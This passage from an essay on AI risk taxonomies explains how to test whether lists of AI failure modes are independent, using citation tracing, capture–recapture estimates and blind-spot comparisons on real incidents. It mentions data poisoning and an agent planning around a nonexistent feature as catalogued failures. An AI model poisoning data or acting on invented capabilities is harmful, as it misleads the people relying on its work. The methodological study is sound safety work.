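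This is a good defence of the entries on a list, but only a partial one of its completeness. A reviewer can test an inherited entry by looking for examples of it, but finding a missing entry requires a fresh search. A compiler who starts from an old list may be less likely to look beyond its headings.

Researchers may also borrow categories in order to agree with one another. Abdelnasser and colleagues adopted the MLCommons categories to stay compatible with other researchers' work, because test results are hard to compare when every laboratory defines harm differently. A common list is better for that purpose than ten independent ones, but once everyone has adopted it, its popularity is no longer evidence that it covers the subject.

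### How to test for independence

An analyst can begin by recording which earlier lists each list cites, which ones its compilers say they adapted, and which people worked on both it and an earlier list. The analyst can then group lists that share a source and count how many groups, rather than how many documents, include an entry. Dates also help. If an entry appears in one list in 2022 and then in several lists that cite that one, the later lists add little independent support.

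This method is limited because compilers may cite a list without using it, or use one without citing it, and they rarely cite the course where they learnt about a failure. Wording can reveal some of the unacknowledged copying, since two lists are unlikely to share an odd category or the same mistake by chance. A shared entry such as "data poisoning" is weaker evidence, because any competent compiler might include it.

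Where the borrowing is clear, the analyst can remove the copied entries before counting. In the example with 30 copied entries on each list, this leaves two lists of 30 with about 5.3 entries in common. Capture–recapture then gives 30 × 30 ÷ 5.3, or about 170 failures outside the common source. Adding back the 30 copied entries gives 200, the correct total. However, the estimate is very sensitive to chance because so few matches remain. It would be 330 if the compilers happened to share three of their own entries, and about 143 if they shared eight.

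Sometimes almost nothing is left to compare once the linked categories are set aside. Dong and colleagues published a record linking eight of their nine categories to entries in MAST. Someone comparing the lists without knowing this might report that MAST covers 89% of the newer list and take that as confirmation of both. The remaining category, in which an agent plans around a feature that does not exist, accounts for only five of the 122 failures. One category cannot support any conclusion about overlap, so the two lists provide no independent check on each other. Other compilers could help readers by publishing the same kind of record.

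Neither method detects the influence of similar training. To detect it, an analyst can adapt Knight and Leveson's comparison, using real incidents that neither compiler has seen. Suppose the incidents include 100 types of failure, of which the first list omits 40 and the second omits 50. If the omissions were independent, about 20 types would be missing from both lists (40% × 50% = 20%). If 35 are missing from both, the lists share a substantial blind spot, whether or not anyone copied. The test works only for failures that have already happened and been recorded.

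The most direct approach is to commission new lists from teams that have no contact with one another. Some precautions from the 1986 experiment would be useful here, such as answering questions in writing so that no team picks up extra hints in conversation. An earlier experiment on N-version programming had used separate specifications in three specification languages, but the same person had written all of them, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in form. Similarly, if a sponsor gave every team the same examples of AI failures, all the teams might list those examples.

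The teams should differ in what they know as well as where they work. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* names several groups whose views its three sources lack, including users, affected communities, legal experts and specialists in fields such as healthcare and energy. One team could work entirely from incident reports. Capture–recapture would tend to overestimate the total from such different lists, as with the engineer and the lawyer, so the lists would be more useful for finding missing failures than for estimating how many remain unlisted.
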